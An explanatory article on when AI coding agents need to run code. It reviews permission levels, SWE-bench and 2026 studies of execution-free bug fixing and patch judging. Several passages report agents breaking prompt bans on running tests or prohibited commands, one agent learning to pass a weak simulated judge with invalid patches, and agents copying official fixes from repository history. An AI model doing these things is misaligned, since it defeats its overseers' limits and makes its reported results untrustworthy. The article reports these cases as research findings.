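# Which programming tasks need code execution, an environment or network access

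## What does it mean for a programming task to need execution, an environment or the network?

AI coding assistants are tools, built on large language models, that help people write and maintain software. They differ in what they are allowed to do. A suggestion-only assistant returns text, which a person accepts or rejects. A write-only assistant may read, search and edit a project's files but may not run its code or tests. A coding agent works in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and using the output to choose its next step. If a company allowed only the first two kinds, what help would its developers lose?

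Such a rule mostly gives a person the chance to read code before it runs. It is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes an action makes outside the text the assistant returns, such as deleting files or sending requests. It protects less than it seems to, because the code can still have those effects once someone runs it. A clean-up script with a wrong path will delete the same folder whether an agent or a developer runs it. Edits are a little riskier than suggestions, since many web frameworks restart automatically when a source file changes, and the new code then runs without anyone typing a command.

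### The parts of a software project

GitHub's *About repositories* defines a repository as the place that holds a project's code, its other files and each file's revision history. GitHub is a website where a large part of the world's open-source projects keep their repositories. Users report bugs and ask for features there by opening issues. A developer who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainers merge or reject. A diff is the line-by-line difference between the old code and the new. A patch is a diff saved in a file that a standard program can apply to another copy of the code.

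Most projects depend on software from elsewhere in order to run. Each such piece of software is called a dependency. One example is pandas, a widely used Python library for handling tables of data. Developers usually download dependencies over the network from public package indexes. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of the program with a known input and compares the result with the expected one. To run even a small test, a machine needs the project environment, which consists of the right version of the programming language, the dependencies, the configuration and sometimes a database.

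Developers often pack the environment into a container, an isolated process that holds everything the program needs and doesn't rely on anything already installed on the host machine (Docker, *What is a container?*). According to *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), containers need recurring upkeep, because someone has to maintain a tested container image for every repository and every release that an agent works on. Many teams also use continuous integration (CI), which GitHub defines as a process that builds a project and runs its tests automatically once a person commits a change. The CI server may therefore already run code that neither the developer nor the assistant has run.

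Execution means running the project's code, tests or scripts and seeing the output. Listing files or searching them for a word does not count, although both use terminal commands. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction in their experiments, which restrict test frameworks and Python scripts but not the commands for listing, printing and searching files.

### Five permission levels

An assistant's permissions can rise through five levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

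1. Suggest. A developer asks for a pattern that matches British postcodes and pastes the answer into a form.
2. Edit files. The assistant renames a function and corrects the forty files that use the old name.
3. Run code offline. The assistant changes a date calculation, runs the tests, sees two of them fail and corrects the change.
4. Run code with restricted network access. The assistant downloads a new release of a web framework from an approved package index and finds out what the upgrade breaks.
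5. Act on live services. The assistant adds a column to the production database. A live service is any running system outside the project whose state the code can read or change.

The levels are ordered by how far a mistake can reach, and tasks at higher levels are not always more useful. Many valuable tasks only require editing files, while another task may need a live service just to read one number from it. Running code offline can also do harm, since a program without a network connection can still wipe the disk it runs on.

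*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, describes four layers of an agent's environment. The first is the file system, meaning the repository's files and folders. The second is a terminal with basic commands for looking around. The third is a sandbox, which combines the first two in a controlled space where an agent can search and edit files, but it lacks the dependencies to compile or run the software. Only the fourth layer, a container made for the specific task, can run the project's tests.

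NVIDIA's file system, terminal and generic sandbox layers all correspond to the permission level for editing files, because none of them lets the project run. Running code offline needs the task-specific container. A suggestion-only assistant needs none of the layers, and NVIDIA's scheme has no separate layer for the network or live services. The layers are ordered by how much upkeep and computing power they need, which matters to a laboratory that wants to train agents on hundreds of thousands of examples, while the permission levels are ordered by how much can go wrong.

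The meaning of "no execution" varies between studies. In their execution-free set-up, Ludwig and colleagues bar the agent from using Python, even for a one-line sum, and from using the installers pip and apt. They also ban mypy, which checks for type errors by reading the source code without running it. Lin and colleagues withhold the project's dependencies in their most restrictive prompt-based condition but leave a bare Python interpreter available. An assistant could catch a mistake under one set of rules that it would miss under the other, so results from the two experiments are not strictly interchangeable.

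### What running code is for

Much of the confusion about whether a task "needs" execution comes from failing to distinguish writing a change from checking it. Lin and colleagues describe a repair agent's usual loop as inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running the tests and revising. Only the test run executes anything. An assistant can write a correct patch without it, but would then lack evidence that the patch is correct.

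Checking code does help an assistant write it, and how much it helps depends on what the check returns. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that work through code, describes several kinds of feedback. A compiler reports structural errors before the program starts. Tests report pass or fail, the signal that agents use most. A fuzzer, which runs a program on generated inputs until it crashes, returns the input that caused the crash. A bare "fail" may only lead the assistant to look at the same lines of code again, whereas a crashing input gives it information that nobody had before the run.

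A task may need its code run without the assistant having to run it. For example, a change to a payment form should be tested before it reaches customers, but the developer can run it on a laptop, or the CI server can run it after the pull request. The assistant then gets the result later, and only if someone passes it back. This may add only a few minutes to a one-line fix, but when a fault takes fifteen attempts to pin down, each attempt takes up a person's time.

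Some information about a program is in the project's files, which are the code, comments, configuration and tests. Run-time information, such as timings, actual data values, the order in which threads take turns and the replies of other services, appears only when the program runs. Ludwig and colleagues, who argue for execution-free training, concede that it can work poorly for bugs such as race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first.

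The line between information available as text and information that requires running code is not sharp. When users paste error messages and logs into issues, a write-only assistant can read that run-time information as ordinary text. Conversely, the outcome of a million-step simulation may follow strictly from its source code and input, but no human reader will work it out by reading them. *Code as Agent Harness* lists as an open question how far a language model can work out such results without running the code.

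### The sorting test

A task needs a run only when the right answer depends on a fact that the assistant cannot get without one. Tasks can therefore be sorted by asking which fact decides the right answer and where that fact can be read. A fact counts as readable if a careful reader could work it out from the text with reasonable effort.

| Where the deciding fact is | Example | Lowest level at which the assistant can get it unaided |
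|---|---|---|
| In the text of the request | A wrong bound in a pasted loop | Suggest |
| Elsewhere in the project's files | Every place that uses a function | Edit files |
| In a run of the program | Which of two versions is faster on this machine | Run code offline |
| On the public network | Whether a library's newest release still has a certain function | Restricted network access |
| In a live service | Whether the customer table holds duplicates | Act on live services |

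A person can always give a fact to an assistant with fewer permissions by copying it into the request. You can tell very little from a task's name, since "fix this bug" can belong in any row.

A shop's sales report for December should have 31 rows, one for each day. The shop was closed on the 31st, so the last row should show zero, but the report stops at the 30th.

Suppose the program builds the rows with the line `for day in range(1, 31)`. Python's `range` stops before its second number, so the loop ends at 30, which is an off-by-one error. An assistant that can only suggest code can correct the pasted line to `range(1, 32)`, because finding the error takes only the line, the rule for `range` and the fact that December has 31 days. Running the program would confirm the correction but isn't needed for the diagnosis.

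Now suppose the program has no loop and instead uses pandas to total the sales by day with `sales.groupby("day")["amount"].sum()`. The `day` column is categorical, with a fixed list of permitted values from 1 to 31. According to the pandas documentation, the result includes only the values that occur in the data when a setting named `observed` is true. This became the default in version 3.0.0 (*What’s new in 3.0.0 (January 21, 2026)*, 2026). If only day 31 has no sales, the line gives 31 rows under version 2, with a zero in the last, and 30 rows under version 3. The symptom is the same as that of the faulty loop, and the line of code is identical in the working and broken reports.

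The diagnosis here depends on the installed version of pandas. If the repository contains a lock file, which lists the exact versions to install, the assistant can read the version there. If the repository specifies only pandas 2.0 or later, the same code can give 31 rows on a laptop set up last year and 30 on a server set up last week. A developer then has to check the machine itself, by running a short command that prints the version and pasting the result.

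Fixing the problem takes less information than diagnosing it. Writing `observed=False` into the line gives 31 rows under either version, so a suggestion-only assistant can propose that without knowing which version is installed, if its training data or the request covers the changed default. The same release of pandas also changed what it means to add one day to a time when the clocks go forward in between. In the US Eastern time zone, 08:00 on 8 March 2025 plus one day used to give 09:00 and now gives 08:00.

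### SWE-bench, the common yardstick

Ludwig and colleagues measured their agents on tasks from SWE-bench, as did Lin and colleagues. This benchmark separates producing a solution from checking it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled it in *SWE-bench* from 2,294 real GitHub issues in 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. The model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the developers fixed the problem, and it has to return a patch.

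The grader then resets the repository, switches to the environment for that release, installs the project, adds tests that the model has not seen, applies the patch and runs the tests. Some of these tests failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the patch breaks nothing else. The median task has one test of the first kind and 51 of the second. Every test has to pass, and a missing result counts as a failure. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the patch meets this standard. The tests check for regressions much more thoroughly than they check the fix itself, which often has only one test.

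The grader runs code even when the agent doesn't. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents that couldn't execute code did almost as well on these tasks, but the official tests still ran in a clean container at the end. A good score under this restriction is evidence that an assistant can produce a correct change without running it, but not that a team could ship that change without running it.

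*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) lists three faults in the original collection: vague issue descriptions, misleading tests and fragile environments. These faults led OpenAI to release SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, each reviewed by three annotators. Later variants, which *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) surveys, add other programming languages, issues that involve images, and longer tasks. Each new language needs its own tools for running tests. For example, the Java track that *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes keeps the same measure of success but evaluates repositories through Java's build tools, Maven and Gradle.

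How Jimenez and colleagues chose the tasks matters more for the question of execution than any of these repairs. They collected 93,139 pull requests and kept 11,407 that developers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed test files. They ran each candidate's tests before and after the developers' fix, and discarded candidates that failed to install or run, or where no test went from failing to passing. They built the environments by hand, reading each project's instructions to work out the Python version, dependencies and installation command. An agent on SWE-bench therefore starts with a working environment and a problem whose solution can be checked with repeatable tests. Work that consists of getting a project to install, or that depends on the behaviour of someone else's live service, was unlikely to be included.

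## How well can a model predict what code will do without running it?

No procedure can predict everything about every program. The standard proof concerns the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a function called `halts` always determined this correctly. A second program could then call `halts` on its own code and input, loop forever if the result is yes, and stop if the result is no. `halts` would be wrong about that program either way, so no such function can exist. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from stopping to any property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. So no procedure can always tell whether two programs behave identically on every input.

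The theorem only rules out a procedure that always answers, is always right and works on all programs. Prediction is possible if one of those requirements is dropped, and the result of `return 2 + 2`, for example, is clear from reading it. Analysis tools usually give up some precision. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a "may" analysis reports every behaviour that could happen along with some that couldn't, while a "must" analysis reports only behaviours that can happen but misses some. Language models are often right, but they offer neither guarantee, and their wrong answers look much like their right ones.

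Many everyday questions about code fall outside the theorem. A test usually runs the program on a fixed input with a time limit, so a reader with all the facts could work out the result by following the steps one at a time. In practice, there may be millions of steps, and some of the facts may be missing.

### Predicting a program's output

The simplest way to measure this ability is to give a model a program and an input and ask for the exact output. CRUXEval introduced this kind of test in 2024 with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and frontier models now score about 99% on it. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) kept the functions and changed the inputs. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%. GPT-5.2 predicted the correct output for every input on 56% of the functions, compared with 97% for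 Gemini 3 Pro.

Both models did worse on inputs that make a function crash. Gemini 3 Pro predicted the right error 49% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 15%. The models were prompted for an output value, which may have led them to give a normal-looking one instead of an error. Still, developers who are debugging usually care about the run that crashes.

Longer programs are harder to predict. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contest problems. Each case has a short run and a longer run of the same program, and two questions about the values of variables during the longer run. The models had no tools. The table gives the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, counting missing replies as wrong.

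| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.5% |
| Variables partway through a loop | 65.5% | 7.5% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 11.8% |

In one case the program runs a loop five times on the shorter input and 1,002 times on the longer one. Longer inputs also change which branches the program takes and how large the answer is, so the drop isn't due to length alone. The questions about variables are the closest to debugging, where a developer wants to know what a value was just before something went wrong and can get it exactly with a print statement.

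The benchmark includes one routine from a real library, a network-optimisation algorithm in the Python package NetworkX. The best model setting correctly answered 6 of 120 questions about it, and the other six settings answered none correctly. One routine can't represent all library code, but this result shows that scores on a harder program can be far below the 93% achieved on short runs.

Getting better at this exercise doesn't necessarily make a model better at maintenance work either. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with Meta's Code World Model in which adding recordings of Python runs to the training data raised the CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9% but left the SWE-bench Verified score almost unchanged. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* (Bogomolov and Zharov, 2026) tested how well models predict test outcomes, error types and resource use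 on SWE-bench Verified, and even frontier models did only modestly well. Some outcomes also depend on more than the code. *MLE-World* (2026), which describes a model that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments, lists the data, the available libraries and the execution budget as further inputs.

### Comparing two patches without running the tests

Developers need to know whether a change will pass the tests more often than they need the exact output of a long loop. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), a paper from Meta, studies a version of the question about tests. It calls two patches "equivalent modulo tests" if the repository's test suite gives the same pass and fail results for both. This definition replaces the undecidable question of whether the patches behave the same on every input with a finite question about the tests. A patch equivalent in this sense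 to the developers' own fix meets SWE-bench's standard of correctness, though the two may still differ on an input that no test covers.

The agents could search and read the repository but couldn't run its code or tests. They could run small, separate Python scripts to check how the language behaves, which is slightly more than a write-only assistant is allowed to do.

Ugare and Chandra compared free reasoning with a template that the agent had to fill in:

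1. State what each patch changes and what the tests check. These are the premises.
2. For each relevant test, trace the code under each patch and predict a pass or a fail.
3. Name a test on which the patches differ, or explain why there is none.
4. Draw the conclusion from the definition of equivalence.

The result resembles a proof written in English. A person can check it more easily than a long record of an agent's actions, but no program verifies it.

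The first experiment used 170 pairs of patches that different agents had written for the same bugs. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and some looked alike but had different test results. With Claude Opus 4.5, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% and took about 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the gain came on equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%, compared with a rise from 78.6% to 82.9% on the other pairs. About half of the 19 remaining errors were the kind most harmful in code review, where the agent called two patches equivalent although only one passed the tests.

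The second experiment compared 200 agent-written patches, half of them correct, with the developers' fixes. Opus 4.5 reached 86.0% accuracy in a single reply based on the issue and the two patches. Letting it also read the tests and explore the whole repository raised accuracy only to 87.0%. Adding the template, which required it to account for each test, raised accuracy to 93.0%.

### A function with a misleading name

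One of the pairs comes from Django, where a bug affected two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. The year 476, for example, should appear as "76". Patch 1 returns the last two characters of `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Patch 2 divides the year by 100 and writes the remainder with two digits.

Python's built-in `format` function would pad 476 to "0476", whose last two characters are "76". Patch 2 also gives "76", so the agent that reasoned freely stopped there and declared the patches equivalent.

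The agent with the template had to trace the call to `format`, so it searched for a definition and found Django's own `format` function, which expects a date, at line 340 of the same file. Python looks for a name in the current function, then in the surrounding file, and only then among the built-ins, so Patch 1 calls Django's version. That version tries to read the day from 476, but a plain number has no day, so the program stops with an `AttributeError`. The test for early years fails with Patch 1 and passes with Patch 2.

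A text search of the project's files could find the deciding fact, but the agent had to think to look for it. Running the test would have exposed the error even if nobody had suspected `format`.

### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Ugare and Chandra found three main kinds of error among the verdicts that Opus 4.5 still got wrong on the 200 patches. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function did without tracing it to the end. Sometimes it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that the difference wouldn't affect any test. And when the source of a third-party library was absent, it guessed a function's behaviour from its name. More careful reading can fix the first two kinds of error but not the third, because the library's source isn't there to read.

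*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that guessed what functions did from their names. It compared two pieces of C++ code that were identical except that one checked a value with `has_value()` and the other with `IsEmpty()`. The agent declared them equivalent because functions with those names are usually opposites. It kept making mistakes about the pair even after the researchers supplied both definitions, so missing source code was only part of the problem.

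An easy partial remedy is to read the library's source, which is often already on the developer's machine. This doesn't require running any code, so a company could allow a write-only assistant to do it. It won't help with libraries that come only as compiled code, or when the server has a different version of the library.

As a more ambitious remedy, Sistla and colleagues translated the agent's explanation into logical statements and checked them with a program. The check confirmed the reasoning in 13 of 20 cases about uninitialised variables and caught 6 of 8 wrong verdicts about equivalence. It tested whether the conclusion followed from the agent's claims, but not whether those claims matched the source code.

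Finding a fault is harder than judging a finished patch. Ugare and Chandra gave agents a failing Java test and asked which lines caused the failure, withholding the error message to keep the task from being trivial. Opus 4.5 found every faulty region within five guesses for 47.8% of 90 bugs with the template and 43.3% without it. The template did not improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's results. In ordinary work, a developer can provide the error message.

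### Newer code and no reference fix

The 93% depends on having the developers' fix to compare with, which someone who needs a new bug fixed doesn't have. In 2026, He and colleagues retested the same template on newer repositories with agents that could see the tests but not the fix and had no Python interpreter. They used Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than the one in the original study. On patches from SWE-bench-Live, it scored 68.8% with the template and 69.5% without it. On patches from DeepSWE, it scored 69.0% with the template and 65.5% without it. Both samples were balanced, so guessing would give 50%.

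He and colleagues' own system does slightly better, at about 71% on both sets. In it, a separate program rejects the agent's verdict until the agent has cited an existing line of code for each required claim, but the program can't check whether the line supports the claim. They ran the other methods only once each, so a gap of two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

Models that judge patches without running them mostly err by accepting faulty ones. He et al. report accuracy and an F1 score, which combines the share of faulty patches a judge catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. On DeepSWE, these two figures imply that Opus 4.8 with the template accepted 57 of 100 faulty patches and rejected only 5 of 100 good ones.

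The two studies differ in several ways, so the missing fix can't explain the whole drop from 93%. The DeepSWE tasks are large, with a median solution of 844 lines, and He and colleagues paired good and bad attempts at the same task. The models are also less likely to have seen the newer code in training, whereas Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that SWE-bench problems may be in the training data.

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to judge patches by reading the repository. Given a random correct patch and a random faulty one from SWE-bench Verified attempts, the model scores the correct one higher 81% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4. On a set covering several languages, the rates are 72% and 60%. The model also sees the reference fix. Its verdicts are still useful for training other models. An agent trained on them resolved 62.0% of SWE-bench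 Verified issues, compared with 62.4% for one trained on real test results. Training can tolerate many wrong verdicts because they are spread over thousands of examples, but a developer deciding whether to merge one change relies on a single verdict.

### Replacing the container with a model

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) went further and simulated the whole test environment. A real sandbox carries out the agent's file searches and edits, but when the agent runs a script or a test, a language model predicts the output, including error messages. After the agent submits its patch, a second model writes a test report and a pass or fail verdict. Both models were trained on recordings of agents working in real containers.

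Sun and colleagues gave the same agent real output in one experiment and simulated output in another, then ran the real tests on its final patches in both. The agent resolved 68.4% of tasks with real output and 60.2% with the best simulator. It resolved 59.4% when the simulator was GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model with no special training in simulating output. The most accurate simulator's test verdicts matched the real ones 77.0% of the time.

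Simulated output may help an agent no more than having no project environment. Zeng and colleagues found that frontier models scored 3.0 to 13.9 points lower without one, and the 8.2-point drop with the simulator falls within that range. The models and set-ups differ, so this isn't a direct comparison. An invented error message could also lead an agent to try to repair code that works. Both of the simulator's models receive the developers' fix, so the method is mainly limited to training on bugs that someone has already solved.

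In one run, Sun and colleagues also trained an agent against a weak simulated judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. The agent learned to submit short, invalid patches that the judge passed.

### Turning execution on and off

If models predict behaviour imperfectly, running the code should help them. *Gistify! Codebase-Level Understanding via Runtime Execution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests this. An agent receives a repository and a command, such as one that runs a particular test, and must write a single file that produces the same output without the rest of the repository. To succeed, it needs to know which code the command executes.

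The table shows how often the file worked when the agent could not run code and when it could, for the two strongest models in three agent programs.

| Agent program | GPT-5, without / with execution | Claude Sonnet 4, without / with execution |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 51.0% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 55.3% |
| SWE-agent | 30.7% / 46.0% | 56.7% / 57.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 58.7% / 60.7% | 58.7% / 61.3% |

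Execution added three points or less in all but one case. The exception was GPT-5 in SWE-agent, where Lee and colleagues traced the low score without execution to formatting mistakes in the copied test. The agents made little use of the ability to run code. Lee and colleagues had expected them to study the original program with tools such as a debugger, but the agents didn't.

A smaller experiment on 50 tests from pylint, a Python code checker, suggests that better use of run-time information might raise success rates. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 42% of the tests without help, 48% when prompted to predict the sequence of calls first, and 56% when it could look up a recording of the real sequence. The difference between the last two results is only four tests. Long runs were again the hardest. The success rate was 21% on a set of tasks chosen for long or widely spread runs, about half the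 same agent's rate on an ordinary mix of tasks from the same repositories.

### Relying on predicted results for 100 changes

At 93% accuracy, about 7 in every 100 verdicts are wrong, and the developer doesn't know which ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is about 1 in 1,400. The 93% figure is uncertain by about 3.5 percentage points either way because it comes from only 200 patches.

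The harm from the model's errors depends on how many of the changes are faulty. Half the changes in Ugare and Chandra's sample were faulty, but a team's mix may be very different. The next table gives the expected errors for three mixes. The middle column assumes that the model is right 93% of the time on both good and faulty changes, because Ugare and Chandra give only an overall figure. The last column uses the rates implied by He and colleagues' results on DeepSWE, where the model had no reference fix.

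| Faulty changes among 100 | At 93%: faulty passed / good rejected | Without a reference fix: faulty passed / good rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 / 6.3 | 5.7 / 4.5 |
| 50 | 3.5 / 3.5 | 28.5 / 2.5 |
| 80 | 5.6 / 1.4 | 45.6 / 1.0 |

With 10 faulty changes, the 93% model is quite useful. Its main drawback is about six false alarms, which could be cleared by running the tests on every change it rejects. The model without a reference fix is closer to what a developer would have for new work, though DeepSWE's tasks are larger than most everyday changes. That model passes more than half of the faulty changes, and running the tests only on the changes it rejects would miss them.

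## How much does running code help with fixing ordinary bugs?

A model may write a working patch even if it can't reliably tell whether the patch works. The direct way to measure what execution adds is to give an agent the same bugs with and without permission to run code, then compare the resolve rates. Two research groups published such comparisons in 2026, with conflicting results. Lin and colleagues found that commercial agents lost about one percentage point on average without execution, while Ludwig and colleagues found losses of 10 to 14 points for several open models.

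The difference matters to a company considering a write-only assistant. It might readily accept one more unfixed bug in every hundred, but fourteen more would take up a lot of its developers' time.

### The two experiments

Lin and colleagues took the first 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the same benchmark. Three agents tried to fix each one. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to "xhigh". OpenCode, an open-source agent, used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent worked under five settings, which makes 3,000 attempts:

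- **No execution.** The prompt forbids tests and project scripts, and the machine lacks the project's dependencies.
- **Budget of one.** The prompt allows one test run.
- **Budget of three.** The prompt allows three.
- **Cost reminder.** The agent may run anything, but the prompt asks it to consider whether each run is worth the cost.
- **Free execution.** The agent may run anything.

Each row of the table covers 100 issues, so the figures are both counts and percentages of issues resolved.

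| Agent and issues | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Free execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

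Unrestricted execution changed the commercial agents' scores by 1, 3, −1 and 2 points compared with no execution, an average gain of 1.25. The results with execution budgets are harder to interpret because the agents could ignore the budgets. With a budget of one, Claude Code launched more than six test commands per issue. OpenCode launched about 13 per issue on Lite with the same budget, compared with 11 when it had no limit. Lin and colleagues attribute OpenCode's best scores to a single well-chosen run, but the agent launched more than one.

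Claude Code tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue despite the prompt's ban on execution, and got a usable pass or fail about 0.4 times. To check whether these runs had raised its score, the researchers blocked the test commands in the tool itself and repeated the 100 Verified issues. Claude Code then resolved 63, four fewer than with free execution. Codex had followed the ban almost perfectly, and its score still fell very little.

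Ludwig and colleagues tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in different programming languages. They ran the models with OpenHands, an open-source agent program. NVIDIA trained SWE-Hero-32B to imitate the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B.

| Model | Verified, without / with execution | Gap | Multilingual, without / with execution | Gap |
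|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% / 80.2% | 10.7 | 57.2% / 74.1% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% / 71.3% | 14.4 | 50.7% / 64.3% | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% / 69.6% | 10.2 | 44.3% / 54.7% | 10.4 |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 57.7% / 62.2% | 4.5 | 42.2% / 44.1% | 1.9 |

The models in NVIDIA's table resolved between 77% and 96% as many issues without execution as with it. Claude Code and Codex resolved 97% and 99% as many, respectively. The studies differ on whether the loss is trivial or substantial, but neither suggests that an agent needs to run code to fix most of the bugs it can fix.

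### Could chance explain the conflict?

Lin's experiment is fairly small, so its low average might be luck. Since each agent tried the same issues under both settings, only the issues whose outcome differed between settings affect the gap. Across the 400 pairs of attempts by the two commercial agents, 21 succeeded only with execution and 16 only without it.

Gap = (21 − 16) / 400 = 1.25 points

Standard error = √(21 + 16 − (21 − 16)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 1.5 points

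The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 4.2 points. This calculation treats the 400 pairs as independent, although both agents worked on the same 200 issues. If the two agents' results were perfectly correlated, the standard error would be about 2.1 points and the interval would reach 5.5.

MiniMax-M2.5's gap of 10.7 points has a standard error of about 2.7 if we treat its two scores as coming from independent samples of 500 issues. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because both scores come from the same issues. The two studies' gaps differ by 9.45 points, about three times the combined standard error of 3.1, so chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

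The result with the tool-level block, the strictest version of Lin's ban, is much less certain because it comes from one agent on 100 issues. Claude Code's outcomes changed on 15 of these issues when the prompt alone imposed the ban. If about as many changed under the block, the interval around the four-point gap would run from roughly −4 to 12 points, so the block could have caused a loss as large as MiniMax-M2.5's.

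Lin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any agent on either set of issues, but that doesn't show the difference is negligible. With 100 issues per comparison, they could rule out a gap of more than five points in either direction only for Codex on Verified.

### Did both scores come from the same agent software?

A fair comparison would change only whether the model may run code. Ludwig and colleagues say they used OpenHands both with and without execution, but their figures with execution match scores published elsewhere. MiniMax reports the same 80.2% for its M2.5 model in Claude Code, averaged over four runs. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) lists 71.3% and 69.6% as the published scores of the two Qwen models.

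Three of the scores that Ludwig and colleagues report match published scores to a tenth of a point. This suggests that they may have reused the published scores, although they don't say so and their own runs could have produced the same numbers. If they did reuse the MiniMax figure, their 10.7-point gap is between OpenHands without execution and Claude Code with it.

M2.5's score can vary by about four points depending on the agent program. MiniMax reports 76.1% in OpenCode and 79.7% in Droid, and Ludwig and colleagues list 75.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Measured from that lowest score, M2.5 would lose 6.3 points without execution. Using the lower score makes little difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which scored 70.6% in SWE-agent and 72.4% in the runs in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. It would still lose about 14 points.

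Published scores can also be too high because agents sometimes find the official fix in a repository's later history and copy it. Ludwig and colleagues removed that history from their tasks, but note that other groups often don't say whether they did the same.

SWE-Hero provides the least doubtful comparison in NVIDIA's table, because there was no earlier score to reuse. Its losses of 4.5 and 1.9 points are much closer to Lin's results. NVIDIA also tested two smaller versions of the model on the multilingual set, and their scores hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 27.9% without execution and 29.2% with it, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 38.4% without it and 37.5% with it.

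*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three sets of tools for Claude Code and Codex: their usual tools, a command line with read-only file tools, and a single tool for running code. Pass rates on 100 SWE-bench tasks and a separate set of computation tasks varied by less than three points between the sets of tools. All three let the agents run code, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of removing execution. The results do make it less likely that small differences in tools explain NVIDIA's larger gaps.

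### Agents that are used to running code

Banning execution deprives an agent of information and disrupts its habits. MiniMax trained M2.5 in hundreds of thousands of working environments, so the model may have learned to rely on them. An agent that keeps trying to run tests after a ban may run out of turns before it finishes the patch.

NVIDIA's training data contains some evidence of this. Ludwig and colleagues told Qwen3-Coder-480B not to run Python for any purpose, but had to discard 35% of its attempts because it used prohibited commands. They explain that these commands return nothing useful and can trap the model in endless loops. They could discard such attempts when collecting training examples, but an agent that gets stuck during a benchmark fails the task.

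They then trained SWE-Hero on 300,000 of the attempts that had followed the rule, and on 13,000 attempts with execution. SWE-Hero nearly matched Qwen3-Coder-480B without execution, at 57.7% against 59.4%, but trailed it by more than seven points with execution. This fits the idea that practice teaches a model to cope without running code, but it would also fit if the smaller model makes poorer use of test results and so loses less without them.

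Long reasoning may also compensate for the lack of test results. In Lin's study, Codex used more than 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per issue even without execution, and Ludwig and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't evaluate specialised reasoning models. But such long reasoning can't be necessary, because Claude Code used fewer than 70,000 tokens per issue without execution and lost only one to three points.

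### The bans and the programming languages

NVIDIA's ban was stricter than Lin's, which let agents use a basic Python interpreter. With a bare interpreter, an agent can check whether `range(1, 31)` includes 31 or whether a regular expression matches a date. It can't import Django to see how a web page behaves, because the dependencies are missing. The interpreter therefore helps with small mistakes but probably wouldn't add ten points to an agent's score. Neither study measured its effect separately.

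Lin's issues and SWE-bench Verified are all in Python, so differences between languages don't explain the conflict either. On the multilingual set, the loss grew sharply for MiniMax-M2.5, stayed about the same for Qwen3-Coder-480B and shrank for the other two models. So a team working in Java or Rust can't assume it would lose more than a Python team, but it has less reason to rely on Lin's Python-only figure.

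Several of these differences together probably explain the results. Lin's commercial agents obeyed the ban or recovered quickly after breaking it, and could work out most fixes from the code alone. Some of NVIDIA's open models depended more on feedback, and a mismatch in agent software may have exaggerated at least one gap. Zeng and colleagues found losses of 3.0 to 13.9 points for frontier models. That range covers most of the gap between the two studies' results, so it is hard to dismiss either result as a fluke.

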